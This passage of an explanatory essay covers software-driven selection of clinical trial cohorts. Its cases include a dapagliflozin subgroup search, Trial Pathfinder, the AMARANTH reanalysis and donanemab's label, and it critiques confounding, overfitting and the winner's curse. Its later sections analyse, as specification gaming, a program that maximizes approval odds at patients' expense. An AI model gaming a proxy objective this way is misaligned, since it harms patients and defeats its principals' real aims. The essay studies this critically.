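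Li and colleagues first tried to reproduce this result by trial emulation, which means imitating a randomized trial with health records. They applied most of the trial's main entry rules to patients at the Mayo Clinic and found 9,014 who qualified, of whom only 149 had taken dapagliflozin. The other 8,865 took standard heart failure medicines without it and served as the placebo group. They then matched treated patients to untreated ones who had seemed about as likely to get the drug. Among the matched patients, the hazard ratio for death was 1.68, which suggests harm but was not statistically significant.

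They next looked for patients in whom the drug might work better or worse. They used an S-learner, which fits a single model to predict death from a patient's characteristics and whether the patient took the drug. They ran each patient's data through the model twice, once with the drug and once without. The prediction with the drug minus the prediction without it is the estimated effect for that patient, so a negative number means a lower predicted risk of death on the drug.

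A decision tree then chose the cutoff that divided patients into two groups. It worked with a transformed outcome:

Y* = Y × [T / p − (1 − T) / (1 − p)]

Here Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the patient took dapagliflozin and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of all patients who took it, or 1.65%. Y* is therefore about +60 for a patient who died on the drug, about −1 for one who died without it, and 0 for one who survived. If everyone had the same chance of getting the drug, the average of Y* in a group would estimate the difference in death rates between its treated and untreated patients. But one death among the 149 treated patients counts as much as about 60 deaths among the others, so a few deaths could decide where the cutoff fell.

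The tree set the cutoff at −0.035. Li and colleagues called the patients below it the beneficial group and everyone above it the harmful group, so the harmful group also included any patients with a small predicted benefit. The beneficial group had 47 treated patients and the harmful group had 102.

Finally, they turned the two groups into eligibility criteria. They used more decision trees to find combinations of baseline facts, such as diagnoses and current medicines, that roughly picked out each group. They joined several combinations with "or" to form candidate cohorts, ranked these on criteria that included overlap with the original groups, size and number of deaths, and estimated the hazard ratio in each cohort that qualified. A final cohort needed a hazard ratio below 1 if beneficial or above 1 if harmful, with p < 0.05 in either case. The criteria selected for the beneficial cohort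 were based on type 2 diabetes, not taking a certain class of heart failure drug, and having had no recent heart attack, stroke or heart procedure.

| Patients | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DAPA-HF, randomized trial | 0.83 | 0.71–0.97 |
| Emulation, all patients | 1.68 | 0.83–3.41 |
| Beneficial group | 0.203 | 0.087–0.476 |
| Harmful group | 6.680 | 2.759–16.171 |
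| Optimized beneficial criteria | 0.175 | 0.047–0.650 |
| Optimized harmful criteria | 2.125 | 1.008–4.479 |

Li and colleagues describe no test of their optimized criteria on patients kept out of the search. The criteria appear to select patients whose death rate the drug cuts by more than 80%. Li and colleagues call their survival analysis within the groups "validation", but it uses the same records that produced the groups, as does their repeat of the emulation with the final criteria. Because they accepted only cohorts with p < 0.05, the significant final results provide very little evidence.

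### How a search finds effects that aren't there

DAPA-HF assigned dapagliflozin at random, whereas doctors at the Mayo Clinic chose who got it. If they tended to prescribe it to patients who were doing badly, more of the treated patients would die even if the drug helped them. Matching corrects this confounding only as far as the records contain what the doctors knew. Confounding may explain part of the gap between 1.68 and 0.83. Chance could explain the rest, or even all of it, since the emulation's confidence interval just reaches 0.83.

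The comparison is also weak because follow-up began at the first dapagliflozin prescription for treated patients, but at the latest eligible record of standard medication for the others. The two groups could therefore be at quite different stages of the disease when follow-up began.

Confounding can lead a search to select a group that only appears to respond better to the drug. Suppose doctors gave the drug to their healthiest patients with diabetes and their sickest patients without diabetes. The drug would then seem to prolong life in people with diabetes and shorten it in the others, even if it worked equally well in both groups. A program that minimizes the hazard ratio would select people with diabetes. The transformed outcome doesn't correct this error, because it is calculated as if everyone was equally likely to get the drug.

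A second problem is overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its data. The survival model for the beneficial group shows signs of it. It estimates that severe kidney disease lowers the risk of death by 99.5% and that recent unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack) lowers it by 99.6%. In the harmful group, the estimate is that severe kidney disease multiplies the risk by 2.6. Estimates this erratic usually mean a model has too many variables for the number of deaths.

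The two groups' results are also hard to reconcile with the real trial. About 60% of the emulated patients were in the harmful group. If both groups had similar death rates without the drug, hazard ratios of 0.2 in 40% of patients and 6.7 in 60% would mean dapagliflozin roughly quadrupled the death rate overall. DAPA-HF found a 17% reduction. The Mayo patients differed from the trial's, but probably not enough to explain the difference in results.

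The third problem, the winner's curse, would arise even with a perfectly good model. The best of many noisy estimates has usually benefited from luck, so it is too high. Suppose a drug has the same effect of 0.2 standard deviations in 20 separate groups of patients, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The best of the 20 estimates will average about 0.39, and the best of 1,000 would average about 0.52. If the drug did nothing at all, at least one of the 20 groups would still show a significant benefit about 40% of the time. Candidate cohorts in a real search overlap, which weakens the curse but doesn't remove it.

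The winner's curse can hurt the sponsor too. The formula for trials that count events gives 14 deaths as the number needed for 90% power if the true hazard ratio is 0.175. If the true ratio is 0.83, the trial needs about 1,210 deaths, and one that stopped at 14 would have about a 5% chance of success.

Li and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They warn that small groups may be unstable and that repeatedly exploring subgroups makes false positives more likely. They also note that they studied only one trial and did not compare their method with a wider set of alternatives. They want prospective evaluation and validation on other data before anyone builds a new trial around these groups. In their abstract, they are less cautious and describe the groups as "clinically actionable subpopulations".

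### The same machinery with a different objective

Software can search health records for ways to widen a trial. Trial Pathfinder, an open-source program that Liu, Rizzo and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, also emulates trials and compares hazard ratios, but its developers used it to find criteria that a trial could drop. One of them, the computer scientist James Zou, explained in an interview (Siranosian, 2022, *A conversation with James Zou*) that they did this because cancer trials had become so restrictive that patients struggled to get into them and the results might not hold for the general population.

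The program gives each criterion a Shapley value, a measure borrowed from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It is the average change in the hazard ratio when the criterion joins a set of others:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [HR(S ∪ {i}) − HR(S)]

N is the full set of criteria, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out criterion i. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the criteria count equally in the average.

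In a trial with only two criteria, A and B, the hazard ratio might be 0.80 with neither, 0.78 with A alone, 0.82 with B alone and 0.79 with both. Adding A changes the hazard ratio by −0.02 or −0.03, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.025. Adding B changes it by +0.02 or +0.01, so B's value is +0.015. A makes the drug look more effective and B makes it look less effective. The program would keep A and drop B, and dropping B lets more patients in.

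The developers applied this method to completed trials in non-small cell lung cancer. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments in practice would have met the trials' criteria. Some common criteria, such as laboratory results, barely affected the measured benefit. Relaxing the criteria based on the data doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio for death by about 0.05. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, takes the lower hazard ratio as a sign that cohorts selected by AI may give stronger evidence of efficacy. This is a little misleading, since the improvement came with a broader cohort.

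Trial Pathfinder differs from Li and colleagues' search mostly in its objective. It looks for restrictions that bring no benefit, and so drops criteria that make no difference, whereas Li and colleagues looked for patients with a significant benefit. But because Trial Pathfinder scores each criterion by its effect on the trial's hazard ratio, it would still exclude patients who got a smaller but worthwhile benefit if they diluted the average.

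Trial Pathfinder also depends on the quality of the emulation. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, applied a modified version to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It used two databases and repeated each calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much the Shapley values varied. All nine real trials had found that the new treatment delayed progression or death, but in the better-suited database, the emulations with the original criteria estimated the opposite effect in five. The worst mismatch was for the CASTOR trial, whose hazard ratio was 0.39 in reality and 1.08 in the emulation.

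One reason is that health records contain only some of the information a protocol requires. For example, the study could apply only 18 of one trial's 58 criteria, and about 40% of patients in one database had no recorded score for general fitness. The program dropped an average of two criteria per trial, and its choices sometimes differed between the two databases. In the better database, this added 47 patients and improved the hazard ratio by 0.12 on average. Those figures come from the same records that guided the choice of criteria, so the winner's curse probably inflates them as well. A broader cohort is likely to be more representative, but the estimate used to justify it can still be wrong.

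### Searching a failed trial for a group that benefited

Data from a randomized trial largely avoid confounding, but searching them can still turn up subgroups that appear to benefit only by chance. The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat, a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease by blocking the production of β-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The trial stopped early because the drug reduced amyloid without slowing mental decline. Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed its data in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency* to see whether some patients had benefited.

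They took precautions that Li and colleagues did not. They trained their model on 256 people from a separate research project, using amyloid levels, a genetic risk factor and brain scans. The model then sorted the AMARANTH patients into slow and rapid progressors using only measurements from before treatment, so patients' responses to lanabecestat did not affect the sorting.

Among slow progressors, patients on the higher dose declined 46% less over two years than those on placebo on a dementia scale called CDR-SOB (p = 0.016). The reported effect size and test statistic imply that this comparison involved only about 46 patients per arm. On the same scale, the lower dose made no significant difference in slow progressors, and neither dose did in rapid progressors. On the trial's primary outcome, a different cognitive scale, slow progressors on the higher dose declined 39% less than those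 on placebo, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

One of the five comparisons reached significance, but its p-value was above the 0.01 limit that a simple correction for five comparisons would set. The result does have some support. A broader test of whether the drug's effect over time differed between slow and rapid progressors was significant, and Vaghari and colleagues argue that removing amyloid is likely to help most before much damage has occurred. This makes slow progressors a reasonable group for a new trial, but it does not show that lanabecestat works in them.

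Vaghari and colleagues estimate that such a trial would need 82 patients per arm, compared with 762 if it also enrolled rapid progressors. But if the true effect in slow progressors is half the estimate, a trial with 82 patients per arm would have only about 37% power. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* uses the AMARANTH results to argue that AI can make dementia trials much smaller. *Turning failure into success* also uses them, in a thought experiment that groups the patients differently. Each new grouping of the same patients is another chance to find an apparent benefit by luck.

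### Enrichment while a trial is running

A sponsor can also begin with broad criteria and let early results determine whom the trial enrolls later. Tu and Renfro describe MICRO, a Phase II trial that compared the drug ontuxizumab with placebo in advanced colorectal cancer. The investigators expected certain biomarkers to predict response but did not know what cutoffs to use. At an interim analysis, they tried a range of cutoffs, planning to restrict enrollment only if a marker met a standard of evidence they had set beforehand. None did, and the drug seemed ineffective overall, so they stopped the trial. The trial may have been too small to detect modest differences between patients, but setting the standard in advance kept the investigators from settling on whichever cutoff looked best.

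Oikonomou, Thangaraj and colleagues (2023) used machine learning for the same purpose in *An explainable machine learning-based phenomapping strategy for adaptive predictive enrichment*. They replayed two finished trials, IRIS and SPRINT, as if a program had been guiding enrollment. IRIS tested pioglitazone in 3,876 people who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. SPRINT compared intensive and standard blood pressure treatment in 9,361 people.

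After 50, 100 and 150 outcome events, the program split the patients enrolled so far in half. It used the first half to make a phenomap, a map on which patients with similar characteristics lie close together. It estimated each person's benefit by comparing the treatment arms, giving the most weight to patients similar to that person. It then built a model to predict that benefit from facts known before randomization and tested the model on the other half.

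If patients with high and low predicted benefit appeared to respond differently, the program calculated how many people the trial would need when admitting from 50% to 95% of the remaining candidates. It chose the share that required the fewest people. From then on, candidates with a higher predicted benefit had a better chance of admission, while treatment assignment stayed random.

Across ten simulations, the program reduced the size of IRIS by an average of 15% and that of SPRINT by 18%. The hazard ratios improved slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73 and from 0.75 to 0.72. When the researchers shuffled patients' characteristics so that they could no longer predict response, the reductions in size were no longer significant. This suggests that the original reductions didn't come from noise alone. However, shuffling preserved each treatment's average effect, so the researchers did not test whether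 the procedure could make a useless drug look effective.

The program is designed to produce a smaller trial with enough power, which is close to maximizing approval odds for a given budget. It is less restrictive than a fixed exclusion because every kind of patient who met the original criteria kept some chance of entry. Women made up 32% to 36% of participants in the simulated IRIS trials, compared with 34.5% in the original. Oikonomou and colleagues caution that a smaller, enriched trial could miss rare side effects and reveal less about subgroups. They add that nobody has settled what the label should say for a drug approved on the basis of such a trial.

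### What held-out patients and a new trial can repair

The usual protection against overfitting and the winner's curse is to choose the rule using data from some patients and test it on others. The test patients must play no part in the choice. If the researchers test 20 rules on those patients and report the best one, its result is again subject to the winner's curse.

When there are few patients to begin with, holding some back leaves little data for developing or testing a rule. If Li and colleagues had set aside a third of their records, the test would have included about 50 treated patients. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. Researchers divide the patients into, say, ten parts, develop a rule on nine of them and apply it to the tenth. They repeat this until every patient has been classified by a rule developed without that patient's data.

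In 2005, Boris Freidlin and Richard Simon used the first idea to create a trial design called the adaptive signature design. They published a cross-validated version with Wenyu Jiang in 2010. The trial enrolls patients whether or not anyone expects them to respond. Investigators first test the drug in everyone, using a significance threshold somewhat stricter than 5%. If that test fails, they develop a rule for recognizing responders, called the signature, and test the drug in the patients it selects, using the remainder of the 5%. In the cross-validated version, they obtain the p-value by shuffling the treatment labels many times and repeating the entire procedure, including the search, so trying many rules doesn't by itself make a false positive more likely. Because the trial also includes patients outside the signature, it provides at least some evidence about them.

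Testing a responder group on held-out patients does not remove confounding. If doctors gave a drug to healthier people with diabetes in one half of a hospital's records, they probably did so in the other half too, and the same false responder group will pass the test. Records from another hospital help only if its doctors prescribe differently.

A new randomized trial deals with all three errors, at least for the people who take part. Randomization removes the confounding, and the new patients had no influence on the choice of criteria. If the responder group was not real and the drug does nothing, the trial will usually fail, so a poor search by itself seldom leads to a false claim that a drug works in the patients enrolled.

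It can still exclude the wrong people, and the new trial will not reveal that. Suppose dapagliflozin lowers the death rate by 17% in everyone, and the differences between groups in the Mayo data are noise. A sponsor that runs a large trial in patients who meet the "beneficial" criteria would correctly find a hazard ratio of about 0.83. Patients who meet the "harmful" criteria would have benefited as much. At the death rates in DAPA-HF, treating 1,000 of them would prevent about 22 deaths in roughly a year and a half. But none of them took part, so the trial's results can't correct the mistake, and the only estimate their doctors have is the hazard ratio of 2.1 from the search.

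### Use in pivotal trials

The results of these studies come from finished trials, health records and simulations. None of them reports a pivotal trial in which an AI program chose the cohort, or an approval that such a program distorted. MICRO adapted to biomarker data in real patients, but in Phase II and without AI. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026), a review, describes work such as Trial Pathfinder as "in silico", meaning done on a computer.

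Drug companies are interested in this kind of software. Researchers at Genentech worked with Zou on Trial Pathfinder, AstraZeneca employees co-wrote the AMARANTH re-analysis, and Sanofi paid for the myeloma study. A company that used similar software to set the criteria for its own trial might have little reason to publish the details, so companies may be using it more than journal articles show.

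## Where approval odds and patient benefit separate

The searches so far have gone wrong because of bad data or a bad model. But even if the heart-failure program had accurate data on how much the drug helps each kind of patient, and calculated every cohort's chance of success correctly, it could still choose a cohort that serves patients badly. The chance of success doesn't account for who will take the drug after approval or what the drug will do for them.

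### Three objectives

A program could score a trial design by its approval odds, by the sponsor's profit or by the health that patients gain. In simplified form:

approval odds = P

profit = P × price × number of patients treated − cost of the trial

health gained = P × [sum over all groups of k × u × (δ − c)]

P is the probability that the design leads to approval. For each group of patients, k is the group's share of everyone with the disease, u is the fraction of the group who take the drug once it is on the market, and δ is the drug's true effect in them. The treatment burden, c, includes side effects, clinic visits and anything else patients put up with. It is in the same units as δ, so if c is 0.25 standard deviations (SD), a patient has to improve by 0.25 SD to offset the burden.

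The first formula contains neither u nor c. Approval odds still look like a fair substitute for the other two quantities because P appears in all three formulas, and a drug that never reaches the market earns nothing and helps almost nobody.

In the earlier example, the drug had an effect of 0.5 SD in group A (30% of patients) and 0.1 SD in group B (the other 70%). Suppose the approval odds are 90% throughout, which the sponsor could achieve with a small trial in group A or a large one in everybody. The average health gained per person with the disease, in SD, then depends on the burden and on who gets the drug:

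| Treatment burden (c) | Only group A treated | Everyone treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| 0.15 | +0.095 | +0.063 |
| 0.25 | +0.068 | −0.027 |

With a burden of 0.25, treating only group A gives 0.9 × 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.25), or about +0.068. If doctors treat everyone, the average effect of 0.22 SD is less than the burden, so the result is 0.9 × (0.22 − 0.25), or −0.027. Group A still gains, but group B loses more in total. The losses cancel the gains once about 71% of group B takes the drug. With a burden of 0.05, group B also gains a little, and withholding the drug from them loses about a fifth of the possible benefit. The approval odds are the same in all six cells of the table.

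A program that maximizes P can also choose too narrow a cohort. Suppose a sixth of group A, or 5% of all patients, gain 0.7 SD from the drug, and the rest of the group gain 0.46 SD. Restricting the 168-patient trial to that sixth raises its power from 90% to 99.5%, so the program would favor the restriction. But if doctors then treat only patients like those in the trial, the health gained at a burden of 0.25 drops from 0.068 to 0.022.

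### What a sponsor and a health authority would each choose

Ondra, Jobjörnsson and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies*, worked out which pivotal trial a profit-seeking sponsor and a public health authority would each run for the same drug. The drug may work better in marker-positive patients, and there are three designs to choose from:

- The classical design enrolls everyone and ignores the marker.
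- The stratified design enrolls everyone and tests each patient for the marker. It can support approval for all patients or for marker-positive patients only.
- The enrichment design enrolls only marker-positive patients and can support approval only for them.

For a drug to be approved for everyone based on a stratified trial, the trial must also show some sign of benefit in each group separately. This requires only a one-sided p-value below 0.3, so a drug that does nothing for marker-negative patients would meet the requirement in that group three times in ten.

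The sponsor's payoff is revenue minus the cost of the trial. Revenue depends on how many patients the approval covers and on the price, which is higher the further the effect observed in the trial exceeds a minimum of 0.1 SD. The public health payoff has the same costs but uses the drug's true effect instead of the observed one. In this payoff, the 0.1 SD minimum works like the burden c, so approving a drug with a smaller true effect counts as a loss.

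Nobody knows the true effect in advance, so the calculation averages over a prior, a set of possibilities with a probability attached to each. Ondra and colleagues used two priors, with a main effect size of 0.3 SD:

| Effect in marker-positive patients | Effect in marker-negative patients | Weak evidence for the marker | Strong evidence for the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 20% |
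| 0.3 SD | None | 20% | 60% |
| 0.3 SD | 0.15 SD | 30% | 10% |
| 0.3 SD | 0.3 SD | 30% | 10% |

They also varied the market's value and the costs. Treating the whole population is worth $10 billion per standard deviation of effect in the large market and $1 billion in the small one. Each trial costs $1 million to set up and $50,000 per patient. One version of the small market adds $10 million to develop the marker test and $5,000 for each person screened. They chose the best sample size for each design before comparing them.

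With weak evidence and a large market, enrichment had the highest probability of approval, followed by the stratified and then the classical design, even though it used the fewest patients. But enrichment was never the sponsor's most profitable design, in any of the markets, with either prior, or for any main effect size from 0 to 1 SD. For public health it was sometimes the best. At 0.3 SD, the preferred designs were:

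| Scenario | Best for the sponsor | Best for public health |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence, large market | Stratified, or classical if the marker is rare | Much the same, with classical almost level if the marker is common |
| Strong evidence, large market | Stratified, unless the marker is very rare | Enrichment and stratified almost level, unless the marker is rare |
| Strong evidence, small market | Stratified, unless the marker is very rare | Enrichment, or no trial at all if the marker is very rare |

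Enrichment is less profitable mainly because it gives up most of the market when the drug might work for everyone. Suppose half of patients are marker-positive and the drug has an effect of 0.3 SD in all patients. In the small market, approval for everyone is worth about $200 million, and approval for marker-positive patients only is worth $100 million. A stratified trial can lead to either approval. It may also lead to approval for everyone when the drug does nothing for marker-negative patients, if those patients happen to do well in the trial.

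A health authority gains less from a lucky approval for all patients, because approval does not make the drug work in marker-negative patients. If the authority already has good reason to think these patients won't benefit, enrolling them is mostly a waste. When the evidence was weak, restricting the trial to marker-positive patients (enrichment) was best for public health only when the marker test was free, the effect was small and the marker was fairly common.

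### Profiting from noisy estimates

The sponsor's payoff also rewards imprecise trials. From Ondra and colleagues' figures, we can calculate the expected profit from testing a drug that has no effect in their smallest permitted trial, with 50 patients per arm. The standard error is 0.2 SD, so only a large estimate is significant. A significant result occurs by chance 2.5% of the time, with an average estimate of about 0.47 SD. In the small market, such a result is worth about $370 million, so a 2.5% chance of it is worth about $9 million. The trial costs $6 million, so the sponsor makes about $3 million on average by testing the drug.

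Under the public health payoff, the same trial loses about $8.5 million, which is its cost plus the expected harm to the people who would take the drug. A trial with 200 patients per arm has the same 2.5% chance of a false positive, but it costs $21 million and the effect estimates in its false positives are only half as large. The sponsor would lose about $18 million on this larger trial, so it prefers the smaller, noisier one. Ondra and colleagues found that running no trial was never the sponsor's best option, even when the drug was certain not to work.

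These numbers shouldn't be taken literally. A regulator would probably want more than one trial of 100 patients, and Ondra and colleagues acknowledge that in some countries the price may depend much less on the observed effect. But a sponsor that earns more when an estimate is too high, and can't lose more than the cost of the trial when it is too low, has less reason to pay for precision. Ondra and colleagues found that the best sample size was consistently larger for public health than for the sponsor. *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* (Friede, Posch and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best designs for the sponsor and for public health still differed when the trial could change its enrollment rules halfway.

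### When higher approval odds are worth less

*Adaptive designs for subpopulation analysis optimizing utility functions* (Graf, Posch and Koenig, 2014) compares an enriched trial with a stratified one of the same size, using a simpler model that makes it easier to see approval odds and profit diverge. If marker-positive patients benefit at least as much as the others, the enriched trial always has the better chance of some positive result. Even when both groups benefit equally, the stratified trial has a lower chance because it tests two hypotheses and must meet a stricter standard on each.

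The sponsor's score is 1 if the drug is approved for the full population and a smaller value if it is approved only for marker-positive patients, whether or not the drug works. The public health score can be 1 only if both marker-positive and marker-negative patients benefit. If only marker-positive patients benefit, any approval gets the smaller value.

In the cases below, 30% of patients are marker-positive. The drug is certain to work in them, and there is a 30% chance that it works equally well in everyone else. Each score is a share of the highest possible score.

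| Value of a marker-positive approval | Sponsor: enriched | Sponsor: stratified | Public health: enriched | Public health: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The sponsor's scores imply that the enriched trial has about an 88% chance of success and the stratified trial about 49%. A program set to maximize approval odds would choose enrichment in every row. In the first row, where the value of an approval is proportional to the number of patients it covers, enrichment is the wrong choice for both the sponsor and public health. In the second row, it is wrong for the sponsor and about neutral for public health. It is right for both only in the third row.

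Graf and colleagues also tried a public health score that penalizes approval for too large a population, which would suit a drug with serious side effects. In the second row, the enriched trial's score stayed at 0.61 and the stratified trial's fell to 0.55.

Neither model accounts for doctors giving the drug to patients outside the approved group. In Ondra and colleagues' formulas, approval for marker-positive patients brings no gain or loss among marker-negative patients, because none of them takes the drug. Enrichment does well for public health on the assumption that u is zero in group B.

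### Labels wider than the trial

The FDA sometimes approves a drug for more kinds of patients than the sponsor tested. In *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022) compared the pivotal trials of 105 new drugs approved from 2015 to 2017 with the drugs' labels. For 21 of the drugs (20%), the label covered a broader population than the trials had. The label was broader in disease severity for 14 drugs, in disease subtype for six and in the other medicines patients were taking for three, with two drugs counted in two categories.

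The count includes drugs whose trials enrolled a few of the patients in question, often 5% or less of the total, and not all of these trials were deliberately enriched. Some of the extensions are also reasonable. More than 80% of patients in the angiotensin II trial had shock caused by sepsis, but the label also covers other forms of shock in which the blood vessels widen. Feldman and colleagues think the drug may well raise blood pressure in those too.

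They are more doubtful about edaravone, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. A later analysis of an early study suggested that the drug worked in a subset of patients with milder and more recent disease. The sponsor limited its pivotal trial to such patients, and the trial succeeded. Using software to search old trial data and then running an enriched trial follows much the same sequence. The FDA then approved edaravone for ALS without restricting its use by disease severity or duration.

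The agency reasoned that ALS varies so much in its course that it may not be possible to identify a stage at which edaravone stops helping. But only trials that excluded patients with more severe disease had found a significant and clinically relevant benefit. The drug's initial list price was more than $189,000 for the first year. Some private insurers decided to pay only for patients similar to those in whom the trials had most clearly shown a benefit.

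A broad label weakens the sponsor's main reason for avoiding an enriched trial, although doctors may not treat everyone the label covers, as the insurers' restrictions show. In Graf and colleagues' model, if a trial in marker-positive patients earns the sponsor as much as approval for everyone would, the sponsor's score equals its approval odds, and enrichment is always the best choice.

### Donanemab

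The treatment rules for Eli Lilly's donanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, don't require the tau scan that patients needed to enter its pivotal trial. Tau is a protein that forms tangles inside nerve cells as the disease advances, and the trial required brain scans showing both amyloid and tau. The company screened 8,240 people and randomized 1,736. A tau scan outside the trial's limits was one of the most common reasons people failed the screening.

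The tau scan was a form of prognostic enrichment. Earlier research had found that patients with less advanced tau were less likely to get noticeably worse within 18 months, about the length of the trial, and a trial can't show that a drug slows decline in patients who wouldn't have declined on placebo. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, the FDA (2024) describes the exclusion of patients with no or very little tau as "primarily a statistical consideration". Excluding them let the trial detect an effect with fewer patients.

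The donanemab trial succeeded. According to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, a 2026 review, patients with low or medium tau who took the drug declined 35% less over 76 weeks than those on placebo, on a 144-point scale of thinking and daily functioning. When the analysis also included patients with high tau, the reduction was 22%. Eli Lilly planned the trial's size around the low and medium group, according to a company document.

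Lilly did not propose a tau test for the label, and the FDA did not add one. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (July 2024) directs doctors to confirm that a patient has amyloid and to start treatment at the stage of mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, "the population in which treatment was initiated in the clinical trials". This describes the stage of disease accurately but omits the tau requirement. The label's description of the trial mentions that investigators used tau scans to select patients but does not state that they excluded those with no or very little tau.

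There is a good case for treating those patients anyway. Donanemab acts on amyloid whether or not tau is present. Patients with little tau are usually at an earlier stage, with less damage to their brains, so the FDA thought they might be more likely to benefit but would take longer than 18 months to show it. About 200 of them received the drug in an additional study without a placebo group. Their amyloid and two blood markers of the disease fell about as much as in the main trial. However, nobody measured whether their memory or daily functioning declined more slowly.

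Donanemab also burdens patients with monthly infusions and repeated brain scans. In the main trial, 36% of patients on the drug had swelling or small bleeds visible on a scan, compared with 14% on placebo. Most had no symptoms, but some cases were fatal. These problems usually occur early in treatment, whereas any benefit to a patient with little tau may take years to appear. For these patients, c in the earlier formula is known but δ is not.

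The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes* (2024) record that all 11 advisers voted that the drug worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks in the trial population. Some worried about extending the results to patients with very little or no tau, but most opposed requiring a tau scan because it would be impractical and could limit access to treatment. *Donanemab* (Rabinovici, Selkoe and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert recommendations for doctors, doesn't require a scan either, but suggests using one, if available, to estimate a patient's likely benefit.

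The trial was not designed to show whether leaving out the tau test was right. A program maximizing approval odds would have had good reason to choose the tau criterion, and would have made the same choice whether the drug would help or harm patients with little tau.

Regulators can also approve a drug for a narrower group of patients than the trial enrolled. About 17% of patients in the donanemab arm had two copies of a gene variant, ApoE4, that raises the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. A patient leaflet on the website of the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care describes the drug as a treatment for people with one copy or none.

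### When enrichment serves patients

One objection is that enrichment is often the best design for patients, so a program that favours it will often do good. For groups A and B, treating only group A gives the most benefit when the burden is between 0.1 and 0.5 SD. Trastuzumab, with its risk of heart damage, probably fits this pattern. Ondra and colleagues also argue for excluding patients who are unlikely to benefit, because it is unethical to randomize people to a drug that is likely to leave them worse off than standard care.

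If the sponsor can't afford a large trial, enrichment can help patients even when everyone would benefit from the drug. With 84 patients per arm, an unselected trial has only about a 30% chance of success, so at a burden of 0.05 its expected health gain is 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.05. A trial of the same size in group A gives about 0.12, even though group B gets nothing. Only the much larger unselected trial does better, with a gain of 0.15.

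The case for enrichment is therefore strong when there is good prior evidence that the excluded patients have little to gain, or when a broad trial isn't feasible. Doctors also need a practical test for the marker, and they need to use it if the drug has a substantial burden. Ondra and colleagues found that a stratified trial may be worth much more when it is uncertain whether marker-negative patients benefit. They also point out that wrongly restricting a drug's development to one group is unethical because it denies the others an effective treatment.

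A program that maximizes approval odds doesn't check any of these conditions. For a trial of a given size, it will select group A whether the burden is 0.05 or 0.25, and whether or not doctors will be able to tell the two groups apart.

### Specification gaming or conflict of interest

A skeptic could say that none of this is specification gaming, because the sponsor wants approval, the program delivers it, and the instruction never included patients' interests. On this view, the problem is an ordinary conflict of interest between a company and the public, one that existed long before anyone used software to choose a cohort.

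Ondra and colleagues' results suggest that a company seeking profit would not want to maximize its odds of approval, because the design with the best odds was never the most profitable. In the first row of Graf and colleagues' figures, choosing enrichment raises the chance of success from 49% to 88% but cuts the sponsor's expected return by almost a third. If a sponsor asked for the highest chance of approval as shorthand for commercial success, it would get a trial that met the request but earned less than another design would have. This is a case of specification gaming in which the sponsor is the first to be harmed.

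If a program raised approval odds by excluding too many patients, the company would often catch it easily. Somebody would notice if a proposed trial led to a label for only 30% of patients. The loss would be harder to see if the program added a dozen criteria that each removed a few percent. Some sponsors may also want approval above everything else. A small company with a single drug and little cash might sensibly prefer an 88% chance at a small market to a 49% chance at a larger one, and a program that chose the enriched trial would have done what the company intended.

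The skeptic has a stronger case when the label covers more patients than the trial did. A sponsor that can expect a broad label gets the high approval odds of a narrow cohort and the revenue of a broad one, which serves the sponsor but neglects patients' interests. The FDA knew which patients the edaravone and donanemab trials had excluded and gave reasons for including them in the label, so although it may have judged wrongly, it wasn't deceived. That weakens the charge that such programs game the approval standard, whose purpose is to ensure that drugs help the people who take them.

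The term "specification gaming" fits best when a sponsor uses approval odds as a stand-in for something else it wants, whether profit or benefit to patients. The sponsor can correct that mistake itself by giving the program a better objective. If the program already maximizes what the sponsor wants and the result is still bad for patients, changing the objective would cost the sponsor money. The sponsor then has little reason to change it unless regulators or payers change what it earns.

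## What trial results lose outside the trial

A drug's average effect in any group of patients depends on which types of patient the group contains:

average effect = sum over all types of (share of type × effect in type)

In the running example, a trial in group A alone finds an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations (SD), but the average in the target population, which is mostly group B, is 0.22 SD. The drug has the same effect on each patient in both cases, and only the shares of groups A and B differ.

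If the drug improved both groups by 0.5 SD, the formula would give an average of 0.5 SD whatever the groups' shares, so a narrow trial would do no damage. The average effect differs between the trial population and the target population only if they differ in some characteristic that changes the effect. For example, a trial with too few women can still give the right answer for women if the drug works equally well in both sexes.

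Whether a patient characteristic changes a drug's effect can depend on the scale used to measure that effect. As with prognostic enrichment, a drug's relative effect may carry over from high-risk to low-risk patients while its absolute effect does not. Much of the disagreement about how well trial results generalize comes from researchers measuring effects on different scales.

### Reweighting a trial

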